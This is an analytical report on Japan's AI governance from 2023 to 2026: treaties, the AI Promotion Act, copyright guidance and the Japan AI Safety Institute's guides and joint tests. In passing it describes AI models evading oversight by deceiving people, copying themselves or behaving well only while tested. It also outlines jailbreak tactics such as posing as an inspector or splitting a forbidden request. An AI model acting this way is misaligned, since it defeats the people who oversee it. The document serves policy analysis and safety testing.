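The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but did not mention extinction. They attributed this risk to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation that frontier AI might amplify.

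In the Bletchley Declaration, governments recognised misalignment as a source of catastrophe but did not specify what a misaligned system might do. The Hiroshima code of conduct gives developers a checklist of dangerous capabilities but does not explain why a model might use them. Together, the two texts come close to the description of loss of control that scientists now use. The Japanese government had accepted both by early November 2023.

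The table puts the five questions to all three texts, for grave risks only.

| Question | AI Strategy Council's summary, May 2023 | Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the drafters name the risk? | Cyberattack, and weapon-making as ordinary crime; no loss of control | CBRN, cyberattack, self-replication, chain reactions | Catastrophic harm, misuse, issues of control |
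| Do they describe its mechanism? | Briefly: chatbots give up dangerous information more easily than search engines do | For weapons and cyberattack; not for self-replication | In a phrase: systems out of line with human intent |
| Do they attach a measure? | Existing law, filters on answers, research | Testing before and after release; protection of model files | Safety testing by developers; shared research |
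| Does some body get staff or money? | No | No | No |
| Does any duty fall on developers? | They should obey existing law and disclose more | Voluntary actions | A "particularly strong responsibility", with no means of enforcing it |

### Did Japan write grave risks for foreign readers only?

Apart from cyberattack, the domestic list covered everyday harms, and even the council's examples of cyberattack were mostly modest, such as attack emails that checking tools fail to catch. Timing explains some of the contrast with the G7 code. The council wrote its list in May, in fifteen days, two months before the American commitments and five months before the code. A domestic text written after the code would be a fairer test, because its drafters would have had the code's list to work from.

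The other half of the claim fails because Japan's experts did not draw up the list of grave risks. Japan chaired the process, kept the United States and the EU in it, and accepted the list. At Bletchley it was one of many signatories. There is no good evidence that Japanese officials proposed any of the grave risks. The closest thing to a Japanese contribution on control dates from Takamatsu in 2016.

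After October 2023 the Japanese government could no longer treat CBRN misuse and self-replicating models as fiction, because its prime minister had endorsed a text that asks developers to test for both. Japanese officials also presented what followed as a product of the process. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes its founding in its introduction as "following the Hiroshima AI Process".

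### From code to questionnaire

Japan put its diplomatic effort into widening support for the process. On 2 May 2024 Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at the OECD. The group started with the support of 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to *Shaping Global AI Governance* by the Washington think tank CSIS. It had 59 members in November 2025 and 66 in March 2026, when it met in Tokyo and adopted an action plan. Companies and organisations can join a parallel Partners' Community, which had 38 members by then and carries no financial or other obligations, according to the ministry's slides. Membership in either shows support for the spirit of the process but does not commit a government to test anything.

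The G7 tried to give the code some force through reporting. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, ministers asked the OECD for ways to monitor whether companies followed it, and 20 organisations in ten countries tested a questionnaire that summer. The full version opened on 7 February 2025. The ministry lists 19 organisations, seven of them Japanese, in the first batch of answers, published that April, while *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), counts 17.

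By November 2025 there were 24 reporting organisations:

- **Japan (9):** ABEJA, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank.
- **United States (7):** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and a research and education company in Palo Alto.
- **Elsewhere (8):** two German companies, two companies of the Canadian TELUS group, one company each from Israel, Denmark and Romania, and a South Korean preparatory school.

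One more organisation had joined by May 2026. More of the reporting organisations come from Japan than from any other country, which suggests that Japanese companies take the process seriously, or at least that the ministries encouraged them to. Yet most of the 24 do not build frontier models, and a school's answers, for example, do not help in judging the risk that a model might help someone make a pathogen. Meta and xAI, which build very capable models, were not on the list, and neither was any Chinese developer. Only organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhere to the OECD's AI principles, may report.

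The questionnaire is also vague about grave risks. Its seven sections follow the code's actions and mix fixed choices with free text. In the ministry's sample question on identifying risks, the OECD asks how an organisation defines or classifies the risks related to AI. A company can answer by sorting its risks into privacy, bias and copyright, even if it has never tested for the capabilities in the code's first action. Companies therefore don't have to address the code's list of seven risks when they report.

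The ministry refers to supervising and confirming compliance with the code. Its listed conditions are that respondents give accurate information, answer every question and report once a year, with no requirement for an outside check. Publication still has some value because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare answers, and a false statement about testing would be on record, but it is less effective against omissions.

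Officials now want to make reporting easier. At a November 2025 meeting in Paris, OECD staff proposed standard answers to choose from and separate versions for companies that develop AI and companies that use it. Separate versions could help by allowing harder questions for frontier developers. Japan's negotiator asked for consideration for small and medium-sized companies and for reports that are easier to read. The OECD had opened a trial of a revised version by March 2026.

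After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, a successor to Bletchley that Japan also attended, the ministry's staff noted that the focus seemed to have shifted from safety to opportunity. But on 2 June 2025 CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, asked the G7 leaders to require the termination of AI systems that evade human control, a requirement the code does not contain. When the leaders met in Canada two weeks later, they adopted a plan to help smaller companies use AI, in which they cited the Hiroshima process as a way to build customers' trust.

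## 2024 and 2025: business guidelines, copyright, misinformation and the AI Promotion Act

In the two years after Bletchley, Japanese ministries wrote guidelines for companies that develop or use AI, and a government committee explained how copyright law applies to AI training. The Diet passed a law giving the largest online platforms new duties and, in May 2025, passed the AI Promotion Act, Japan's first law devoted to AI. Of these four texts, only the platform law carries penalties.

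Before the Act, a government study group listed the existing laws that applied to each of 14 AI risks. It wrote "none" for one of them, the risk that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person.

### The Hiroshima code in the business guidelines

In April 2024 the economy and communications ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which absorbed the 2017 draft guidelines. The new guidelines address AI developers, companies that build AI into services, and companies that use it. Their ten principles are human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation.

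The ministries ask companies that work with the most advanced AI systems to also follow the Hiroshima guiding principles, and they ask developers of such systems to follow the Hiroshima code of conduct. The code's items on CBRN weapons, offensive hacking and self-replicating models thus became part of Japan's guidance for its own companies. The ministries set no threshold of computing power, so developers judge for themselves whether these extra requests apply to them.

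Human control also returned, but only as a clause under the safety principle. The 2024 guidelines say companies should keep systems controllable by people where necessary, depending on how serious and how likely a violation of rights could be. In 2016, communications ministry officials had wanted closed tests even when the likelihood of losing control was unknown. Under the 2024 wording, a company can easily treat an unknown likelihood as a low one.

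The ministries released version 1.01 of the text in November 2024 and version 1.1 in March 2025, according to a chronology by CSIS (2025). There is now a version 1.2. *¥1 Trillion and AI Agents*, a guide by Hamamoto on a company blog, presents it as part of Japan's current position as a "soft-law nation".

The clause on control matters most for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In mid-2025 the government was mainly interested in spreading the use of agents. Briefing slides summarising the AI measures in that year's innovation strategy (Foreign Press Center Japan, 2025) list agents under the promotion of AI use, as high-performance AI whose development and adoption the government would encourage.

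### What Japan signed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, a month after the guidelines came out, Prime Minister Kishida and the leaders of nine other countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration at the AI summit in Seoul, the successor to the Bletchley summit. They attached a statement on cooperation in safety science, which their AI safety institutes were to carry out.

The next day, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including Japan, issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which deals with severe risks from frontier AI. Its two main examples are a model that gives non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by deceiving people, bypassing safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers agreed to work on thresholds beyond which such risks would count as severe unless developers reduced them.

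The ministers in Seoul came much closer to describing loss of control than the G7 had in the Hiroshima code, because they included a model's inclination to evade oversight. At the summit, sixteen companies separately committed to set their own risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Two of them, Naver and Samsung, were South Korean, and none was Japanese.

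Officials gave the Seoul texts little weight at home. The Japan AI Safety Institute's factsheet of March 2026 lists five international agreements and reports on AI, from the OECD principles of 2019 to the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, but none from Bletchley or Seoul.

### What copyright and misinformation received

Japan's Copyright Act is permissive toward AI developers. Since 2019, Article 30-4 has let anyone use a work without permission for purposes such as data analysis, provided that the aim is not to enjoy what the work expresses and that the use does not unreasonably harm the copyright holder. Artists and publishers objected to this provision once generative AI could produce work like theirs.

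In March 2024 a subcommittee of the Agency for Cultural Affairs' advisory council responded with its *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*. It concluded that the exception does not protect a developer who trains a model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works. The ordinary test for infringement applies to the model's output, which infringes if it resembles an earlier work and derives from it. Someone who trains a model to draw a particular manga character could therefore infringe copyright both by training the model and by using its pictures.

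The guidance is not legally binding, since only the courts can settle what the Copyright Act means. But a company that ignores the guidance risks lawsuits from copyright holders and criminal charges under the Act, whereas skipping a test for self-replication carries no comparable legal risk.

On misinformation, the Diet amended a law on internet providers' liability in May 2024, and the changes took effect in April 2025. The largest platforms must accept removal requests, have specialists examine them, normally reply within a week and publish their criteria for removing posts. The communications minister can order a platform to comply, and a company that defies the order faces a fine of up to 100 million yen.

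The duty to answer requests covers only posts that violate someone's rights, such as defamation or a sexual deepfake of a real person. It does not cover a fabricated earthquake warning that damages nobody's reputation. In September 2024 a communications ministry panel proposed research into tools that detect AI-generated material and show where it came from. Such tools would help with these cases, but the proposal imposes no obligations.

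The table sets these measures beside what the grave risks had received by mid-2025.

| Risk | Main instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 2024 guidance on the Copyright Act | Nobody directly; courts enforce the Act itself |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | Platform law; criminal law on fraud and defamation | The largest platforms, for posts that violate rights; people who commit the crimes |
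| Cyberattack | Criminal law on viruses and unauthorised access | Attackers, whether or not they use AI |
| CBRN weapons | Hiroshima code, through the business guidelines | No AI developer; existing weapons laws bind the people who make such weapons |
| Loss of control | Clause under the guidelines' safety principle | Nobody |

The table does not include all of Japan's action against cyberattacks. In May 2025 the Diet passed active cyber defence laws, which let the authorities monitor some internet traffic and disable attackers' servers. These laws are not specific to AI.

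### Fourteen risks, and one without a law

In May 2024 the government's AI Strategy Team, a group of officials, drafted a paper on possible AI rules with separate sections on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI and on AI that people were likely to misuse. That July the government set up a study group under the AI Strategy Council to consider whether Japan needed an AI law.

Yutaka Matsuo chaired both the study group and the council. The study group's 14 members included lawyers, industry representatives, a consumer adviser, a cybersecurity strategist and the head of Japan AISI. None had a listed post concerned with biological or nuclear weapons. The group heard from 15 outside people and organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, the parcel company Yamato and the city of Kobe.

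The group finished a draft in December. In the public consultation that followed, the secretariat counted 4,557 comments, all but 340 of them from individuals. The 38 organisations that responded included the music copyright society JASRAC, the newspaper publishers' association, the recording industry's association and a federation for anime film culture. Copyright had an organised lobby, which helps to explain why it got detailed guidance.

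The final version, *中間とりまとめ* ("interim report"), came out on 4 February 2025. In it, the council and study group (2025) wrote that existing law already dealt with the risks of AI to some extent, and that any new system should start from there. To support this, they included a table of 14 risks, among them leaked company secrets, biased hiring, false answers and carbon emissions.

The group matched laws to risks loosely. For the risk that a person absorbed in conversations with an AI commits suicide, it cited the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which mainly assigns tasks to the government. For carbon emissions from AI development, it cited the climate law. It found no law even remotely applicable to the fear that AGI might become uncontrollable.

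The AGI row lists the harm as "social disorder" and does not mention deaths or how control might fail. Elsewhere the group noted only that some people expect AGI to appear, and none of its proposals addresses the empty row.

A general clause that could cover catastrophic AI risk states that if new risks emerge that existing frameworks cannot handle, the government should clarify how those frameworks apply and then consider revising them or creating new ones. The AI Strategic Council's one-page English summary, *Overviews of Interim Report*, similarly calls for continued review of the legal system to deal with future risks. The weakness of this approach is that officials would act only after a risk had emerged, and an AI system that has escaped control may be hard to bring back under control.

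The 14 risks do not include CBRN weapons. The group mentioned them in its introduction and in one sentence near the end, where it left AI-assisted weapons development and cyberattacks to the ministries concerned with national security, much as the council had in 2023. The table does include cyberattacks, with the creation of a computer virus as the example and the criminal code as the response.

The group also discussed general-purpose AI without proposing any rule for it. The EU imposes extra duties, including model evaluation and incident reports, on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A 2023 US order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The December 2024 draft described this order as current policy, but the final version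 added that it had been revoked on 20 January 2025. The group doubted such thresholds because some new models performed well without being large, and it asked officials to consider what else to measure.

It did single out models in wide daily use for government attention. Officials should collect and publish information on their safety. This is sensible consumer protection, but popularity is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because a model with few users could be better at designing a pathogen than the most popular chatbot.

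The group also warned of a systemic risk: many linked AI systems might one day support society's basic functions, and unexpected behaviour among them could throw all of society into confusion. This was similar to the problem of interacting agents that officials had raised in 2016. The group's only advice was to deal with the risk appropriately.

### Why the group relied on existing law

The group could point to three cases prosecuted under existing law, in which people had put a celebrity's face into a sexual video, created a computer virus with generative AI, and used an invented woman to cheat victims out of money.

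The group argued that penalties make rules easier to enforce but can hold back the field they regulate. Lawmakers need time to draft such rules clearly, and the rules adapt slowly. Guidelines can keep up with the technology, but the government then depends on companies' goodwill. The group also believed that companies in Japan take compliance so seriously that they might give up research or new services rather than risk breaking a new rule. It therefore wanted legal regulation "limited to cases where voluntary efforts by business operators cannot be expected" (AI Strategic Council, *Interim Report*, 2024, English translation of the draft).

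The group did want a law to strengthen central direction of AI policy, with a national strategy and clear authority to ask other government bodies for cooperation. It also wanted a law to secure companies' cooperation, because without it officials cannot investigate a serious AI accident or find out how companies use AI. The Japan Times (2024) reported both proposals and led with developers' cooperation after a serious problem. The group also wanted the law to cover foreign companies, because they supply most of the generative AI that people in Japan use. Jiji Press (2024) reported that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told the government to submit a bill soon.

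The group observed that a law can influence companies by stating their duties, even without penalties. This weakens its case for leaving the most serious risks to voluntary action. If Japanese companies are as scrupulous as the group believed, a duty to test the most capable models could have worked without penalties. It would also have cost industry little, because few Japanese companies build such models.

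### The AI Promotion Act, article by article

The Cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. In its outline of the bill, the Cabinet Office gave two reasons for a new law. The first was that Japan lagged behind in AI, ranking twelfth in the world for private investment in 2023 with about 700 million dollars, against 67 billion in the United States. The second was public unease. In an international survey by the accounting firm KPMG, 13% of Japanese respondents thought that current rules made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

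The upper house passed the bill on 28 May (The Japan News, *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill*, 2025), and the Act came fully into force on 1 September. Japanese Law Translation publishes the official English text as *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025).

Article 2 defines AI technology as technology that artificially replaces human cognition, inference and judgement. The definition covers both spam filters and frontier models, and no later article distinguishes between them.

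Article 3, which sets out the Act's principles, gives national security in its second paragraph as a reason for Japan to keep its own capacity for AI research. The fourth paragraph states that developing or using AI "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods" could facilitate crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to people's peaceful lives. The remedy is transparency and "other necessary measures". Helping someone to build a weapon would count as facilitating crime. A system that pursues a goal nobody intended fits the paragraph's wording less well, since its developers might have had good purposes and followed accepted methods.

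The only duty on companies is in Article 7, which requires anyone who develops or provides AI products, or uses AI in business, to cooperate with government measures. The article also asks companies to use AI actively to become more efficient and to create new industries. Article 8 asks citizens to try to understand AI better and to cooperate too.

Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. This gives the Hiroshima code some basis in Japanese law, though only through guidelines, which the AI Strategic Headquarters issued in December 2025. A future government could use the same article to write guidelines on testing for dangerous capabilities.

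Article 16 gives the government the power to investigate. The government is to follow trends in AI at home and abroad, analyse cases in which AI has violated people's rights and interests, and consider countermeasures. Based on the results, it can give companies guidance, advice and information. Officials cannot enter premises, demand documents under threat of a fine, or stop the release of a model. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government may publish the name of a company that breaches its obligations. Article 16 does not mention naming companies, but it allows "other necessary measures".

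Unlike analyzing cases, monitoring trends does not require harm to have already occurred. Officials can therefore ask a developer how it tests for self-replication before anything goes wrong, and the developer has a duty to cooperate. Officials planned at least some work of this kind. The July 2025 slides from Foreign Press Center Japan include gathering information on big technology companies' safety measures and surveying AI use in important industries.

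Article 18 requires a Basic Plan, which the Cabinet must approve and publish. The plan must set out policies for promoting AI, but the article does not require a risk assessment. The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2026), the English version of the first plan, cites this article as its basis.

Articles 19 to 28 create the AI Strategic Headquarters. It can request cooperation from government bodies and, where it finds this particularly necessary, from anyone else. According to *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, a note by the law firm White & Case, the headquarters later created a council of around forty officials and a team of experts in AI technology.

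The Act contains no penalties, and JD Supra's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation in 2025* notes that companies that fail to cooperate face no material sanction. A supplementary article requires the government to review the Act in light of international trends and social change but sets no date.

These are the answers to the five questions for the interim report and the Act, again for grave risks only.

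| Question | Interim report, February 2025 | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the drafters name the risk? | Yes: CBRN weapons, cyberattack and uncontrollable AGI | No, only crime in general |
| Do they describe its mechanism? | Only for linked AI systems, in outline | No |
| Do they attach a measure? | Ministries should consider what to do about weapons and cyberattack; nothing for AGI | Guidelines and information-gathering, for AI of every kind |
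| Does some body get staff or money? | No | The new headquarters, but with no sum or staff set aside for grave risks |
| Does any duty fall on developers? | It proposes a duty to cooperate | Yes, to cooperate, without penalty |

### What the Diet's committees added

Diet committees often attach a non-binding supplementary resolution to a bill they approve, telling the government how to apply the law. For the AI Promotion Act, the lower house's Cabinet Committee adopted a 15-point resolution on 24 April 2025, and its upper house counterpart adopted a 20-point one on 27 May. Neither committee mentioned AGI or loss of control in its resolution.

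Their first point comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. Both committees asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, which they described as making AI act in accordance with human ethics, values and purposes. The Act does not mention alignment research, which addresses the main feared cause of loss of control. But the committees placed the request under respect for human dignity and did not explain what a misaligned system might do.

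Lawmakers were much more specific about other subjects. They asked for action against deepfake pornography, especially images of children, and for easier removal of it. The upper house committee asked for an analysis of AI's effects on jobs, and wanted data centre operators to tell neighbours about waste heat and lost sunlight.

Both committees also recognized that the Act provided no means of dealing with a company that refuses to cooperate. The lower house committee asked the government to devise effective measures against companies that ignore guidance on matters that could create serious risks. The upper house committee extended this request to foreign companies and also asked for a system to detect accidents early. Both asked officials to consider regulation graded by risk if a new danger emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. The study group's table already listed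 a risk with no applicable law, so the government could have started considering such regulation at once.

The first headquarters meeting was held on 12 September 2025, soon after the Act came fully into force, and lasted 20 minutes. According to the minutes, Communications Minister Seiichiro Murakami said that people had pointed to the problems of military use abroad and of humans becoming unable to control AI. He wanted the government to study other countries' strategies thoroughly and bring in specialists before writing the Basic Plan.

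### The argument over a light law

Supporters of the light approach can argue that Japan already had laws against the harms it had seen, which were fraud, defamation and computer crime. They can also argue that officials who don't yet know how companies test their models would probably write bad rules, so it made sense to gather information first. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* describes the interim report as Japan "hitting the brakes" along with its allies, when the European Commission was promising simpler rules and the French government reportedly wanted the EU's AI Act applied more gently.

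The argument from compliance is about Japanese companies, but foreign companies develop most of the models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Both Diet committees doubted that guidance alone would be enough. The public wanted regulation too, though a survey question on whether AI needs it shows little about which risks people had in mind.

Authorities can learn from the first case of deepfake abuse, because police and courts deal with one offender and lawmakers can close the gap in the law before many more people suffer. But an engineered pathogen might kill a great many people in its first use, and advising the developer afterwards would help little. The case for acting in advance against such risks is strong even if their probability is low, and the duties the EU places on developers of the largest general-purpose models show that a government can limit such rules to a few companies.

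Japan may benefit from those duties because the same foreign models are sold in both markets, so tests done for Europe also cover the models sold in Japan. But Japanese officials have no right to see the results. They can ask for them under the AI Promotion Act, and a developer that refuses breaks the law but faces no fine.

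## The Japan AI Safety Institute, 2024 to 2026

If a foreign developer did show its test results to Japanese officials, the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) would be the most natural body to judge them. Prime Minister Kishida ordered its creation in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, and it opened in February 2024. Unlike the drafting committees of earlier years, it has technical staff and a budget. But Cabinet Office officials who reviewed its work in early 2026 concluded that it could not yet evaluate an AI model by itself.

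### A secretariat with no power over companies

The institute's secretariat is within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Ten ministries and agencies founded the institute, and twelve now take part, including the defence ministry and the police. Their joint council, led by the Cabinet Office, sets government policy on AI safety. A steering committee under the institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, decides on projects. Murakami came to the post from IBM's Japanese laboratories and the insurer Sompo, where she is still group chief data officer.

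The Japan AI Safety Institute's July 2026 overview lists three roles for the institute: supporting the government with research and standards, serving as Japan's hub for AI safety, and building international consensus. None involves regulating companies. The government conducts investigations under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act, and the institute is to provide technical help. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan of 7 April for strengthening the institute, lists deepfakes, intellectual property and discriminatory hiring as subjects for that help.

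The institute also has trouble acting quickly. In its March 2026 status report, it calls itself a virtual organisation whose members work under different rules on information and answer to several layers of governance. It contrasts this with Britain, where one ministry makes both policy and technical decisions.

The law around the institute may change. According to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a Cabinet Office working group proposed on 11 November 2026 that providers of AI above a certain capability should have to take safety measures and report to the government. Officials could issue recommendations, and orders backed by penalties. 日本時事新聞 reported that the group's outline a week later applied these duties to AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or CBRNE terrorism, and included foreign providers. Somebody with technical training would have to read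 the reports, so the institute's capacity would matter more than it does under the present law.

### Ten perspectives for evaluating a system

The institute published its two main guides in September 2024 and revised both in March 2025. It wrote the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* for companies that develop or offer systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In the revision it added systems that also handle images and other media. The guide has ten perspectives:

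1. **Control of toxic output:** the system does not give out harmful material, such as information that helps terrorists or criminals.
2. **Prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation:** it does not mislead users or steer their decisions.
3. **Fairness and inclusion:** its output is free of harmful bias.
4. **High-risk and unintended use:** people who use it for the wrong purpose cannot do harm with it.
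5. **Privacy protection:** it handles personal data properly.
6. **Ensuring security:** outsiders cannot tamper with it or extract confidential information.
7. **Explainability:** users can see the grounds for its output.
8. **Robustness:** it stays stable when it receives unexpected input.
9. **Data quality:** its developers keep the data in good order.
10. **Verifiability:** people can check it at every stage, from development to use.

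The guide covers CBRN misuse under toxic output and under high-risk and unintended use. A company follows the guide if it asks its own chatbot how to culture a pathogen and checks that the chatbot refuses. This tests the system's refusals more than its knowledge. A developer of frontier models also has to find out how much the model could help an attacker who had got round the refusals, which requires biologists, long experiments and a version of the model without its safeguards.

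None of the ten perspectives covers loss of control. The closest is manipulation, which concerns systems that mislead their users. A system could satisfy all ten and still hide its behaviour from its overseers, which is one of the capabilities in the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. Verifiability would help after such an incident by giving investigators records to work from.

### How a red-team test runs

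The institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* divides a test into three phases: planning, attack, and reporting with repairs. A test could cover, for example, a chemical wholesaler's chatbot that answers customers' questions about its products.

In the planning phase, the company forms a team that includes chemists as well as security engineers. The team gets a budget, sets up a test environment and agrees whom to alert if it finds something serious. It then writes a risk scenario, such as a stranger obtaining instructions for making a toxic gas, and turns it into attack scenarios. One tester might pose as a safety inspector, while another might split the forbidden request into a dozen harmless-looking questions. The testers run these attacks and log every reply. They then analyse the log, report to the managers and later check that the fixes worked.

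The revised guide includes detailed procedures and sample reports based on the institute's trial on a prototype system, so a company that has never tried the method can use it. The method is weaker for catastrophic risk because testers find only the faults they think to look for, and a model able to recognise a test could behave well until the test was over.

Both guides leave the testing to companies. To help them, the institute released an evaluation tool with test data as open-source software in September 2025, and about ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. The Cabinet Office describes tools of this kind less favorably. In undated slides from early 2026, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, officials write that the institute outsourced an automatic checker for harmful output to NEC and other firms, then published it under its own name.

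### What the joint tests measured

The institute has had more direct experience testing models through a network of ten members: Japan, the United States, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. The network first met in November 2024, when specialists from the United States, Britain and Singapore presented a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are free to download.

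Japan contributed more to the second exercise, in which the partners tested whether a model's safeguards hold in other languages. They used two open-weight models and ten languages: English, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). Both an AI model and human reviewers judged the answers.

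Safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A developer's English-language test results may therefore overstate how safe the same model is for Japanese users. If a weapons-related safeguard fails in one language, an attacker can get the answer in that language and translate it. The AI judge was unreliable enough that people still had to check its verdicts.

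In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the partners tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The partners mostly studied how to run such tests and drew few conclusions about the models. Agents are harder to evaluate because a harmless final answer can follow a harmful action, so a tester has to examine every step.

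According to the Cabinet Office's April plan, Japan leads the network's track on joint testing. Some of the Japanese material comes from outside Japan AISI. In the early 2026 slides, officials note that the National Institute of Informatics built a data set for making Japanese-language models safer, which Japan AISI then gave to other countries in its own name. The joint tests have not covered self-replication, evasion of oversight or help with biological weapons. Britain led the cybersecurity tasks, which came nearest to the grave risks.

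The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Japan AISI has kept up the technical exchanges. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* that Japan AISI held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants.

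### Thirty people, and a prime minister who wanted 200

On 19 December 2025 an AI subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party made an urgent proposal to strengthen the institute. Using the British institute as its benchmark, the subcommittee asked the government to increase the staff from 30 to 60 as soon as possible. It also asked for every ministry to send people and for salaries above civil-service levels so that the institute could hire specialists. The same day, Prime Minister Takaichi told the AI Strategic Headquarters to aim for 200 staff, as in Britain. Four days later, the Cabinet wrote a doubling of staff into the first Basic Plan.

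| Date | Who | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Ruling party subcommittee | 60, as soon as possible |
| 19 December 2025 | Takaichi | 200, on the British model |
| 23 December 2025 | First Basic Plan | About twice the existing number |
| 31 March 2026 | Institute's own count | About 30, including part-timers |
| 7 April 2026 | Cabinet Office's count | 31, including people with posts elsewhere |
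| 7 April 2026 | Cabinet Office's roadmap | 60 in fiscal 2026, 100 by fiscal 2028 |

Japan's fiscal year runs from April to March, so the institute has until the end of March 2027 to reach 60. The roadmap does not include the figure of 200. Less than four months after Takaichi's instruction, her officials were planning to reach 100 in three years.

The Cabinet Office asked ministries to second staff for one or two years, starting between April and July 2026. It had 13 posts in mind, and the list shows its priorities:

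- five for guidelines in fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education, and for data quality and certification;
- three for administration;
- three for AI security and national security;
- one for foreign institutes;
- one for a survey of how people develop and use AI.

The three security posts are the likeliest to deal with catastrophic misuse, and none of the 13 is specifically for loss of control.

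The remaining recruits have to come from the job market. The institute was looking mainly for researchers and engineers, and its status report attributes the difficulty of hiring them to a shortage of AI specialists at home and abroad and to limits on civil servants' pay. The economy ministry and the IPA were revising the pay rules in early 2026. The April count predates most of the planned arrivals, so it does not show how many recruits had arrived by the end of the year. By July, the institute's organisation chart showed three teams, including one for evaluation and research, instead of the six described in March.

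The institute's funding grew faster than its staff. It received 380 million yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and 8.8 billion yen in the one for fiscal 2025, about 23 times as much. The AI budget request for fiscal 2026 also included a new Cabinet Office item of 680 million yen to help the institute and its partners make AI agents secure. The 8.8 billion yen is a large sum for 31 people, but small compared with the more than 400 billion yen of AI measures in that winter's economic package, a figure Takaichi gave when she ordered the expansion.

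A supplementary budget covers a single year, which makes it hard to hire engineers on permanent contracts. The ruling party therefore asked for regular operating grants and for the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for the institute with the economy ministry. Sharing responsibility requires a change in the law, and officials were still studying this in April.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's reasons for spending the money are mostly economic. Its January plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), calls the institute's staff and budget weak and warns that incidents nobody can explain might discourage companies from using AI. The ministry wants to increase private investment in AI. Its targets include one guide and one testing tool for the newest AI systems, three data sets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems.

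### Has it tested a frontier model before release?

In April 2026, the Cabinet Office found that the institute had neither the research staff nor the resources to build evaluation tools and run evaluations itself. Officials noted that institutes in other countries had dedicated test facilities and examined frontier models before release. Japan AISI relied on the results of national research institutes and did not direct their work. It did not check models for deliberate malfunctions, attempts to steer users' beliefs, or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The officials concluded that it produced only guides for companies.

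The ruling party wanted developers around the world to commission the institute to test their frontier models before release. The institute has signed memoranda with two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a summary of the Anthropic agreement, signed on 29 October 2025, the two sides share information on evaluation, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on future technology. *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), the institute's notice of its agreement with OpenAI, dated 29 May 2026, describes exchanges on evaluation methods, benchmarks and cybersecurity. Neither the summary nor the notice mentions access to unreleased models.

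Japan gained access to one of the most capable models of 2026 as a customer. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported on 5 June that the government and some banks and other financial institutions could use Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had unveiled in April that is skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. Using a finished model to find vulnerabilities in one's own software is valuable for defence, but it is different from examining an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities.

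The Cabinet Office wants the institute to build an evaluation environment and use it to assess how people could misuse frontier AI, starting with language models and moving on to agents and robots. The planned tests cover the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, create deepfakes and infringe copyright. Officials expect to test new products from companies that have signed memoranda. Testing could therefore follow the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, though the companies would have to consent.

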